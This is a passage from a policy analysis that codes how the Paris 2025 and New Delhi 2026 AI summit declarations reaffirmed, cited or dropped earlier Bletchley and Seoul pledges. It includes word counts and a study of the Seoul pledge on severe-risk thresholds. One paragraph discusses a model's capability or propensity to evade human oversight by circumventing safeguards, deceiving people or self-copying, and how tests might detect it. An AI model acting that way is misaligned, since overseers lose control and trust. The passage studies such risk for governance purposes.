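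On pledge 12, which covers education and capacity-building, the founding members of the new public interest AI platform said that their initiative would support capacity-building projects. A footnote in the Élysée's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) names these members as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Six of the nine had made the Seoul pledge, so the code is "reaffirmed" for them and "cited" for the rest. The code is not "reviewed" because the members launched the platform at the summit itself and the capacity-building still lay ahead, though one could argue for it since governments had set up the platform.

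Pledge 5 had already been fulfilled, so it needs no code for Paris. Pledge 7, the safety science network, stays on the list. Ten founding members had already formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but the leaders aimed to develop a network that would speed up the science, an aim with no obvious end point.

### What the Paris signatories left out

The most surprising omission from the governments' statement in Paris is the International AI Safety Report, which was delivered on time. The Seoul ministers had looked forward to the final version ahead of the summit in France, and *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts its release one week before the meeting. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British trade association techUK, puts the report first among the summit's results and describes it as the work of 96 experts,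 with an advisory panel that included representatives of 30 countries. Twenty-one of the countries that signed in Paris had been among those looking forward to the report in Seoul. One line about it would have moved pledge 10 from "cited" to "reviewed".

"Cited" is the safer code for pledge 10 in the Paris column, though it is the most debatable code there. The signatories promised a UN scientific panel, which could count as a renewal, but they did not say what it would produce, and governments could create it without ever publishing a report on AI risk.

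The Paris declaration also omits thresholds, although the ministers' proposals on them were due by then. The words "threshold", "frontier" and "severe" do not appear, and "risk" appears once, in the sentence on information integrity. CSIS goes a little too far in saying that AI safety seems to have disappeared from the summit's official documents, since the signatories used the phrase when they praised the earlier meetings, but they did not attach any future work to it.

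The network of safety institutes held its second meeting during the Paris summit. Eight of its ten founding members signed the summit's statement, which does not mention the network. In Seoul, all of those eight except Kenya had endorsed the leaders' intention to "report progress" on safety science, and the Paris statement was an obvious place to do so.

Near its start, the Paris statement lists existing international work on AI by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, but it leaves out the summit series. The signatories left it to four upcoming events, listed at the end of the statement, from the Kigali Summit to the AI for Good Global Summit, "to follow up on our commitments". None of these events belonged to the series, and their organisers had no duty to ask about promises from Bletchley or Seoul. techUK reported that France announced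 India as the next host, but the announcement was not part of the statement. According to CSIS, some European officials were considering asking for the series to end so that governments could concentrate on the UN's work and other existing commitments.

### Three versions of the Paris statement

Comparing three versions of the Paris statement gives a partial check on whether governments cut a fuller passage on Bletchley and Seoul from an early draft. The versions are a draft of 30 January 2025, a copy circulated to EU governments on 7 February, and the final statement of 11 February. The newsletter Transformer obtained the first and printed it in full in *Leaked*. The second is the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

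The paragraph on Bletchley and Seoul is the same in all three, word for word. The list of follow-up meetings did not change either.

One sentence elsewhere in the Paris statement differs between versions. In the EU copy, the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in both the January draft and the final statement they take note of discussions in international forums. The drafts therefore do not form a simple sequence. France may have circulated more than one version at once, or somebody may have reversed a change, but the documents do not show which. The mapping would have been work to report, but nobody had promised it at Bletchley or Seoul, so it makes no difference to the codes.

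The EU copy and the Élysée's version also have a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Transformer's copy and the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lack it. The footnote is a second reference to the earlier meetings, but it concerns scope, not a pledge. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts have such a clause.

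EU governments had chances to ask for a stronger passage on the earlier summits. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), their delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the European Commission submitted a version on 4 February that took account of their comments. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all of them voted in favour two days later. The register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists written comments from Austria dated 31 January, but gives only their title. If any delegation asked for a stronger passage, it did not get one after 30 January. The contents of the two earlier drafts are unknown.

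American pressure in the last days does not explain the silence either. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a Times report that the United States had insisted on no references to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final statement mentions the UN and the environment. It omits existential risk, but so did the draft of 30 January.

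### Did Paris build on the earlier summits?

Critics objected to the draft before the summit opened. Transformer wrote that it failed to build on any earlier commitment and pointed to the missing thresholds. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a "wasted opportunity", and Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, found little in it but platitudes. Their objections also apply to the final text, because the relevant passages did not change.

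Later criticism was similar. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial commitments on safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw only a "cursory allusion" to Bletchley's aims. He also said the summit's discussion of the scientific report was confined to a back room, and Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* said the organisers had pushed it into a side event. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told the Deccan Herald that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to test their systems before release. That would have been a new pledge, so a declaration could omit it and still have reviewed every earlier one.

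The United Kingdom had the most reason to defend the Bletchley agenda, but it did not publicly cite this complaint when it refused to sign. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson objected instead to a lack of "practical clarity on global governance" and to the treatment of national security.

The defence starts from the Paris summit's scope, which EU documents described as broader than that of the previous two meetings. Trust in AI was one of five themes the organisers had planned. Some supporters thought the change was overdue. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats, and eTrade for all praised the turn towards jobs, innovation and the public good. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it a mistake to force the Bletchley goals back into the next summit, because mixing themes would weaken all of them. He wanted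 a separate process for safety and security.

The larger number of countries in Paris is a reasonable argument for not reaffirming the earlier pledges. Thirty-four of the 58 countries that signed there had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul ministers' text. Twenty-one of them are EU members, and the EU had endorsed both, but the other thirteen, including Norway, South Africa and Thailand, had no earlier promises to reaffirm. The organisers could reasonably hesitate to ask them to adopt a plan for severe-risk thresholds in a few weeks.

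Australia, which had sat on the steering committee, gave the most direct answer to the critics. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the statement "builds on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul Summit Declarations", and added that the summit's trust track had worked on the network of safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' commitments.

The month before, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues had asked in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI, for progress updates on the same three items. They accepted that a wider agenda had advantages, and even thought that locking in old commitments might matter more than strengthening them. So the two sides largely agree that officials worked on all three items in Paris and that the governments' statement reports on none of them.

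The critics are right about the text. The wider agenda and new signatories cannot explain why the statement contains no review, since noting that the scientific report had appeared would have committed nobody to anything. Anyone who calls the Bletchley agenda mistaken or outdated is giving a reason to abandon it, which concedes the critics' point about continuity. Australia's claim fairly describes work at the summit, but its only support in the statement is the sentence of praise. The omission also does not look accidental, since Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

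### The codes for Seoul and Paris

The Seoul codes apply to the EU and the 25 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration by then and whose ministers endorsed the Seoul statement. The Paris codes all apply to the EU, along with 23 countries for pledges 1 to 5, eight countries for pledges 6 to 8, and 21 countries for pledges 9 to 12. A second coder could reasonably disagree with the codes for pledge 2 in Seoul and pledges 4, 10 and 12 in Paris.

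| No. | Pledge | Seoul texts, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate on frontier AI risks | reviewed and renewed | cited |
| 2 | Build risk-based national policies | cited | cited |
| 3 | Support an international research network | reaffirmed by 10 countries and the EU, cited by 15 countries | cited |
| 4 | Keep up an inclusive global dialogue | reaffirmed | reaffirmed, as a UN commitment |
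| 5 | Meet again in 2024 | reviewed (fulfilled) | no code, already fulfilled |
| 6 | Back AI safety institutes and their links | new pledge | cited |
| 7 | Develop a network for AI safety science | new pledge | cited |
| 8 | Coordinate safety science and report progress | new pledge | cited |
| 9 | Share best practices and evaluation datasets | new pledge | cited |
| 10 | Produce further scientific reports on AI risk | new pledge | cited |
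| 11 | Identify severe-risk thresholds | new pledge | cited |
| 12 | Promote AI education and capacity-building | new pledge | reaffirmed by 6 countries, cited by 15 countries and the EU |

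## What the New Delhi Declaration did with earlier pledges

The New Delhi declaration, as published on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not mention the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits, severe-risk thresholds, AI safety institutes or the international scientific report. The signatories came closest to acknowledging earlier work when they promised to act "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", but that phrase is too general to count as a citation.

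In the Paris statement, one sentence praising Bletchley and Seoul was enough for nine pledges to be coded "cited". The New Delhi Declaration has no such sentence, so no pledge could be coded that way. Governments either renewed the substance of an unfulfilled pledge or dropped it.

### Nine pledges dropped and two renewed

The New Delhi codes cover more of the original signatories than the Paris codes did. Of the governments that signed at Bletchley or joined the Seoul ministers, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the New Delhi list. The codes apply to the EU plus 27 countries for pledges 1 to 5, ten for pledges 6 to 8 and 25 for pledges 9 to 12. Those ten include the United States and the United Kingdom, which refused to sign in Paris, so omissions from the New Delhi Declaration are evidence about them too.

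The New Delhi Declaration does not mention five of the earlier pledges: the safety institutes, the network for safety science, the promise to coordinate and report progress, the scientific reports and the thresholds. The omission of the scientific reports is the oddest, since Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition at the summit, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. Work on the pledges dropped from the declaration may well have continued.

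For four other dropped pledges, the New Delhi Declaration contains a similar passage that a generous coder might accept as a match. On frontier risks, governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley signatories had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". The sentences are so alike that the New Delhi drafters may have worked from the older one, replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". The New Delhi passage promises no cooperation on either risks or security aspects.

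On national policies, the signatories recognised the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" but did not commit to adopting one. The International Network of AI for Science Institutions has a different purpose from the research network promised at Bletchley. Its members will use AI to do science, while the Bletchley network was for studying the safety of AI.

Pledge 9, on sharing best practices and evaluation datasets, is the hardest to code, but "dropped," with a note that the subject came up, is better than "reviewed." In New Delhi, governments "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, which covers much of what the Seoul ministers planned to share, but they do not connect it with the Seoul plan or promise to contribute to it. One could argue for "reviewed" because the equally weak verb "note" introduced a fact that counted in Seoul, but that fact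 was the scientific report, which was a product of the Bletchley agenda.

The two renewals are weak, and a strict coder would mark both as dropped. The declaration renews pledge 4, on inclusive global dialogue, only by implication. Governments "will work to foster shared understanding" on how AI could serve humanity, which would be hard to do without such dialogue. They did not say where it would take place, and they mentioned neither the UN's planned dialogue nor the next summit in Geneva. On pledge 12, the Seoul ministers were "committed to promoting" AI education, while the New Delhi signatories were "encouraging international collaboration" on skills.

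| No. | Earlier pledge | New Delhi code | Nearest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate on frontier AI risks | dropped | understanding "security aspects" |
| 2 | Build risk-based national policies | dropped | "appropriate policy frameworks" |
| 3 | Support an international research network | dropped | network on AI for science |
| 4 | Keep up an inclusive global dialogue | reaffirmed | "foster shared understanding" |
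| 5 | Meet again in 2024 | no code, already fulfilled | |
| 6 | Back AI safety institutes and their links | dropped | none |
| 7 | Develop a network for AI safety science | dropped | none |
| 8 | Coordinate safety science and report progress | dropped | none |
| 9 | Share best practices and evaluation datasets | dropped | Trusted AI Commons |
| 10 | Produce further scientific reports on AI risk | dropped | none |
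| 11 | Identify severe-risk thresholds | dropped | none |
| 12 | Promote AI education and capacity-building | reaffirmed | collaboration on skills |

The nine pledges dropped in New Delhi are the same nine that had depended on the single sentence in the Paris statement, and the two renewed in New Delhi had also been renewed in Paris. The step from Paris to New Delhi was therefore smaller than the change of codes suggests. Governments had already stopped making promises on the nine subjects in 2025, and in 2026 they also stopped mentioning their earlier ones.

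### The Paris pledges

The new undertakings in the Paris statement fared no better. The best known is the Public Interest AI platform. Eight of its nine founding members, including the host, India, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (Nigeria is again the exception), but the text does not mention the platform. It uses the phrase "public interest" only in the clause about policy frameworks. The project was not trivial. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* lists a $400 million investment in Current AI, an initiative for public interest AI, among the results of Paris.

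The energy observatory and the network of observatories on work are borderline pledges, because the Paris signatories only welcomed the first and recognised a need for the second. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither. In it, governments stressed the importance of energy-efficient AI and took note of principles for reskilling workers, but they did not promise to measure AI's energy use or its effect on jobs. Among the New Delhi documents, only the companies' separate commitments include a promise of evidence on jobs.

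The New Delhi Declaration also omits the commitment, which governments had expressly reaffirmed in Paris, to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel at the UN. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, calls this omission "particularly striking". The panel counts as fulfilled because the UN had already created it, and the General Assembly had confirmed its 40 members by the time India released the declaration, according to *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today. The Dialogue counts as "dropped" because it was not due to meet until July 2026. A promise to "keep addressing" the risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency also lapsed.

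| Paris undertaking | New Delhi code |
|---|---|
| Public Interest AI platform | dropped by 8 of its 9 founders |
| Observatory on AI's energy use | dropped, subject mentioned |
| Observatories on AI and work | dropped, subject mentioned |
| UN Global Dialogue | dropped |
| UN scientific panel | no code, already set up |
| Information integrity and transparency | dropped |

Except in the platform's row, these codes apply to the EU and 51 of the 58 countries that signed in Paris.

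### Counting the words

A word count is a cruder test than coding, but anyone can repeat it. The table covers the six texts that governments agreed at the four summits: the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the Australian government's copies of the three Seoul texts, the Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the Paris statement, and the Indian ministry's copy of the New Delhi Declaration. It leaves out the British chair's statements and the companies' pledges.

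The counts cover the body of each text, excluding titles, section headings and lists of signatories. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but not "safeguard". They ignore context, so the count for "safety" includes "social safety nets" and the name "AI Safety Summit". The last column excludes a summit's references to itself.

| Text | "safe" or "safety" | "risk" | "frontier" | "threshold" | Names of earlier summits |
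|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 15 | 18 | 8 | 0 | none to name |
| Seoul Declaration | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 25 | 22 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris statement | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three Seoul texts together are much longer than the New Delhi declaration, but length cannot explain a row of zeros. A change of vocabulary explains a little of it. The New Delhi declaration uses "secure" once and "security" twice, and these words may cover some of what governments earlier called safety. It has no substitute for "risk".

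Several press summaries of the declaration include things it does not contain. The AFP report describes a cautious tone on risks from misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, but the governments mentioned none of these. Fortune lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, and MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) gives the aim as "safe and trustworthy" AI. A coder who relied on any of these reports would wrongly record continuity with earlier pledges.

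### The draft of 10 February

The draft that the Council of the EU circulated contained none of these references either. The final text makes few changes to it, and two of them correct the English in the sentence about other initiatives, where the draft had "In complimentarily with" and "work to fostering". Somebody therefore edited the one passage that touches on earlier work without adding any names.

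The EU took part in the talks only briefly. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January and was meant for a working party a week later. By 13 February, the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) included the text for approval, which still contained mistakes.

India published the declaration on 21 February, a day later than expected, because the organisers were collecting more signatures rather than cutting passages. The Straits Times' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* quotes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying on 20 February that there were already more than 70 signatures and that "we are just trying to maximise the number".

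No earlier draft of the New Delhi Declaration or insider's account of the talks seems to have surfaced, although a January 2025 draft of the Paris statement did. India may never have mentioned the earlier summits in its drafts, or another government may have had the references removed before 10 February.

### Why the earlier summits disappeared

The simplest explanation is that India wanted to discuss other issues. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) notes that the outcome closely matched the agenda of accessibility and affordability that the broadcaster had reported beforehand. Singh (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, likewise says that the summit prioritized questions that the earlier, safety-oriented summits had not.

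This explains the missing thresholds, but it explains the missing Paris pledges much less well. Public interest AI, energy and work all fall under India's own seven Chakras, so even a host interested only in development had good reason to mention them. India also did not say that it had set safety aside. According to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*, Vaishnaw told reporters that safety and trust were "at the centre". The declaration also has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", where earlier work on safety would have fitted.

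Another possibility is that the drafters left out earlier pledges to secure American endorsement. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The United States endorsed the declaration a day later. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Brookings offers a milder reading, that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary.

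The text is consistent with this explanation. Before Paris, the United States had reportedly objected to any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the UN. The New Delhi signatories mentioned neither existential risk nor the UN, though they referred to AI's demands on natural resources. American pressure would explain the missing UN dialogue better than it explains the other omissions, because India's agenda gives no reason for leaving the dialogue out.

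American pressure explains less about the other omissions. Washington did not avoid the word "safe". Brookings notes that the White House budget office told federal agencies in 2025 to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Kratsios objected to global governance, but naming a past summit does not impose any. There is also no public evidence that American officials asked for any change. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published on the day that Kratsios rejected global AI governance, presented the EU's signature as a way of strengthening it. A text that suits both positions must be vague, but American officials need not have been the ones who made it vague.

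The size of the group matters too. Of the 90 countries, 62 had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul ministers' text, and 34, including Russia, Iran and Egypt, had never endorsed a declaration in the series. It would have been awkward to ask these newcomers to reaffirm a plan about frontier models that they had no part in making. But citing the plan would not have committed them to anything. More than half of the Paris signatories were also new to the pledges of Bletchley and Seoul, and they agreed to a sentence praising both summits. The drafters could also have reported on a pledge in the name of the governments that made it, as the Paris drafters did when they credited the platform to its "founding members".

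The remaining explanation is that each host tends to start afresh. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay published a month before the meeting, described each summit as a tussle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry, in which the original focus on safety had "diluted over time". The declaration fits this explanation because it left out old pledges whatever their subject. The signatories recognised or took note of ten charters, platforms, playbooks and sets of principles, all from the New Delhi summit. Even the closing sentence, in which governments "remain committed" to their shared aspirations, ends with the themes of "the India AI Impact Summit 2026".

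This is a recent habit, however. The British and Korean hosts asked some of the leaders in Seoul to say how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The statement from the Paris summit, which France co-chaired with India, still included a sentence about the earlier summits.

Of the four explanations, only starting afresh covers both the Paris pledges and the safety pledges, so it is the best supported. The others probably made starting afresh easier. The host had a new theme, a reluctant superpower to win over and dozens of newcomers to sign up, so it had little to gain by bringing up old promises. It also had no secretariat to remind it of them.

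### What the declaration's defenders can claim

The New Delhi Declaration has more than three times as many signatories as Bletchley's, including the United States, China and Russia. DFRLab, despite its criticism, credits the summit with making the discussion more representative and calls India's emphasis on health, farming and education a useful corrective to a debate that focuses narrowly on existential risk or corporate competition. Research ICT Africa, which studies African digital policy, goes further, arguing that safety discussions often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore harms already present in its region, such as targeted hate and the erosion of elections. On that view, the declaration had no special reason to include the Bletchley and Seoul pledges, since they came from a small group with its own priorities.

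DFRLab also argues that the summits were never meant to produce binding standards and that practical results are a fairer test. New Delhi does better than Paris by that test, because a later host can check whether the Trusted AI Commons or the science network exists and who uses it. The Paris promise to "keep addressing" a problem can't be checked in that way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long campaigned for AI safety, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that he hoped governments would build binding ones on them.

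These are good arguments for a new agenda, but they don't justify the silence about the old one. A sentence on the UN panel or the Public Interest AI platform would have served the same countries and aims. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Fortune that people discussed those risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, which summarises an essay by the digital policy researcher Marília Maciel, says the new charters and platforms added to a crowded field and raised concern about the lack of follow-through from previous summits.

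The same could happen to the new platforms. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper for an Indian defence think tank, had called for voluntary mechanisms that were also accountable. The declaration's mechanisms are voluntary, but the signatories did not say who would run them, pay for them or report on them in Geneva.

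## The Seoul pledge to develop shared risk thresholds

Of the nine pledges missing from the New Delhi Declaration, only the one on severe-risk thresholds had a deadline. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative set the deadline on 22 May 2024, in paragraph W3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and it passed when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. In those nine months, researchers, officials and companies did a fair amount of work on thresholds. Much of it is public, so readers can see how far the governments got.

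### Paragraph W3, clause by clause

"The World and Japan" Database reproduces both sentences of the paragraph in full. In the first, ministers acknowledge a need for more science and more data on "certain risks", and recognise a need to turn what they already know into "empirically grounded, proactive measures". They do not pledge to meet either need, so the sentence suits a government that wants more evidence before it acts as well as one that wants to act soon.

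The pledge is in the second sentence, which begins "We plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia". That list doesn't include other governments, whereas paragraph 1.2, in which ministers only acknowledge their role in identifying thresholds, adds "the international community". Read literally, W3 would allow a government to work only with its own companies and universities and arrive at a threshold that no other country accepted.

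The ministers' first task was "to identify thresholds" at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The thresholds therefore apply to a model's risk before anyone adds safeguards. A model above a threshold would need safeguards, but its developer could still release it once they were in place. The clause covers design and development as well as deployment and use, so a model could cross a threshold before its release.

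The second task was to define the capabilities "that could pose severe risks". This is easier, because listing dangerous capabilities does not require stating how large the risk is.

The ministers also set a deadline, stating an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the summit in France. They did not say who would write the proposals, who would consider them or whether anyone had to adopt them. A joint paper from two or three governments, circulated in January 2025, would have met the ambition.

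### How the British government described the pledge

In a press release issued the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written "plan to" rather than "agree" and "identify" rather than "develop" in their statement. The press release also added "shared", a word the ministers had used for their intent, vision and values but never for thresholds.

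The next paragraph of the release accurately describes the deadline as an "ambition of developing proposals". But the release also quotes Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, repeating the stronger version: "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

Other writers also overstated the pledge. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, presented the thresholds as prohibitions, which the ministers' statement does not contain. Two months later, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024) said that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of California, Berkeley paper by Raman, Madkour and colleagues, came closer by describing an "intent to define" thresholds.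 But it also said that the ministers had required reporting on who took part, which they had not.

Holding governments to the text they endorsed is fairer than holding them to the press release, which shows only what Britain, as co-chair, wanted the pledge to mean. Quoting "agreed to develop shared thresholds" as the broken promise overstates the commitment, though the weaker promise in the text still required governments to produce something by a set date.

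### The risks that ministers named

The ministers did part of the second task in the statement itself, where they recognised two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks.

One capability the ministers named is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. Non-state actors include terrorists and criminals but not governments, for which the ministers pointed to existing law such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Almost any chemistry textbook would help a would-be poisoner a little, and the ministers did not say how much more help a model would have to give for it to count as meaningful.

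The other risk is evasion of human oversight. The ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to do this by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. A capability test shows whether a model can copy itself when told to, while a propensity test shows whether it tries to during an ordinary task. A threshold for this risk might need both tests, since a model that could escape but never tries poses a different problem from one that keeps trying and fails.

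The list does not include cyberattacks, although the Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity along with biotechnology six months earlier. It also omits nuclear and radiological weapons. The ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by the capabilities they named, which leaves room for others, so W3 invited governments to add to the list as well as make it more precise.

### What a shared threshold would have to specify

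A threshold is a value set in advance above which further safety measures become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguished three kinds by what they measure, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) added red lines as a fourth. The table uses their definitions.

| Kind | What it measures | Example | Main weakness |
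|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computing operations used to train the model | 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | Only loosely related to risk |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, together with the safeguards it then needs | A model that could help terrorists make toxins needs tighter access controls | Tests of capabilities are still unreliable |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | Limits on catastrophic failure in US aviation | Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably |
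| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | No AI system should copy itself without human approval | No agreed definition |

W3 calls for two kinds of threshold. Identifying the point at which "the level of risk" becomes severe would produce a risk threshold, and defining dangerous capabilities is a step towards capability thresholds.

Aviation provides an example of a complete risk threshold, with a defined harm, a maximum probability and a unit of exposure. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing safely and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year at exactly that limit would have an average of one such failure per century.

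Koessler and colleagues do not think AI developers can base decisions directly on risk thresholds yet, because their estimates of risk are too poor. They recommend that developers instead decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. The second step requires a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm.

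Suppose, for example, that governments agree that no single model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Suppose too that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a model which gives good laboratory advice doubles this to 0.2%. The chance that at least one group succeeds then rises from about 2% to about 4%, an increase of roughly two percentage points, or about 200 times the limit. A model that can double a group's chances is therefore above the capability threshold, and its developer could release it only with safeguards that removed about 99.5% of the added risk.

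Every figure in that calculation is open to dispute. A government that assumed there were two such groups instead of 20 would find the same model only about 20 times over the threshold. Countries could agree on a threshold of 0.01 percentage points and still disagree about which models exceeded it, so they also need shared assumptions, or at least a shared way of settling them.

Countries would also have to agree on a baseline. Raman and colleagues advise comparing a model with a suitable base case, to tell a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one. A terrorist with a chatbot might be compared with one who has a search engine, or with one who has last year's chatbot, and the second comparison makes each new model look safer. Countries would also need to decide who runs the tests, when, and what follows if a model fails, which could be a ban, a further round of tests, or a notice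 to the company's board or to a regulator. W3 specifies only that safeguards do not count when the risk is measured.

Estimating the likelihood of an attack may be a matter for evidence, but choosing the level of risk that society should tolerate is a value judgement, as some experts pointed out at a meeting summarised by the OECD (2025). Koessler and colleagues list the trade-offs, which include how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count and what to do about uncertainty. They conclude that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to set risk thresholds. That is a strong argument for a pledge like W3, because companies and academics can supply most of what a threshold needs but have no authority to choose the level for everyone else.

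### The work between Seoul and Paris

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI published their paper in June 2024, soon after the summit. They cited W3 and hoped to start a discussion among regulators as well as companies.

The OECD, to which 17 of the 27 pledging countries belong, then invited public comments from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It asked, among other things, how governments or companies could identify specific thresholds and measure real systems against them. Forty-five people responded. Staff mentioned the Seoul pledges as one reason for the exercise, along with the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and the companies' own policies, but did not say that the ministers had asked for it.

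Alongside this, the OECD ran an expert survey with researchers from GovAI and the University of Oxford. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), and Schuett and colleagues reported the averages. The experts wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and countries to harmonise them (1.14). They opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both (1.08), which matches the collaboration ministers had planned.

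The experts were much less sure what a threshold should look like. A third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. The average response was exactly neutral (0) on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should be barred from release. Participants from companies were also neutral (−0.08) on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, while the others tended to agree (0.70). The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit that this may have suggested they were.

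The OECD's expert group on AI futures discussed the preliminary results on 14 November 2024. Some participants doubted that thresholds suit every case, because they work for speed limits, where danger rises sharply above a certain value, but may not work where risk rises gradually. The group also considered a 2025 project on "red lines" in high-risk industries. According to the OECD's summary, the discussion of future work settled on scenarios of how AI might develop, and nobody proposed drafting a threshold for ministers.

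The following week, on 21 and 22 November, the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) and GovAI held a conference near San Francisco for about 100 invited researchers and company staff. The institute's call for papers, in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), describes it as a "Road to France" event. The organisers asked how developers defined their thresholds, how anyone could check them and "Who should set thresholds and why?" But they organised the whole agenda around the companies' Seoul commitments and did not mention the ministers' pledge. When the UK government announced the conference, it also described the benefit as a clearer focus for companies on their safety plans.

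Raman and colleagues held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November, published a first draft that month and ran an online workshop in December. Their final paper, dated February 2025, recommends thresholds for eight categories of risk, from weapons to discrimination, and so comes closest to what W3 described. Government representatives attended the workshops, but the recommendations are the researchers' own. The researchers also cite a January 2025 report in which the Future Society, an AI policy organisation, urged the participants in Paris to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary ones.

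By then even sympathetic observers had stopped expecting much of the governments. Dennis and colleagues wanted progress updates in Paris on three initiatives, and the ministers' thresholds were not among them.

### What reached Paris

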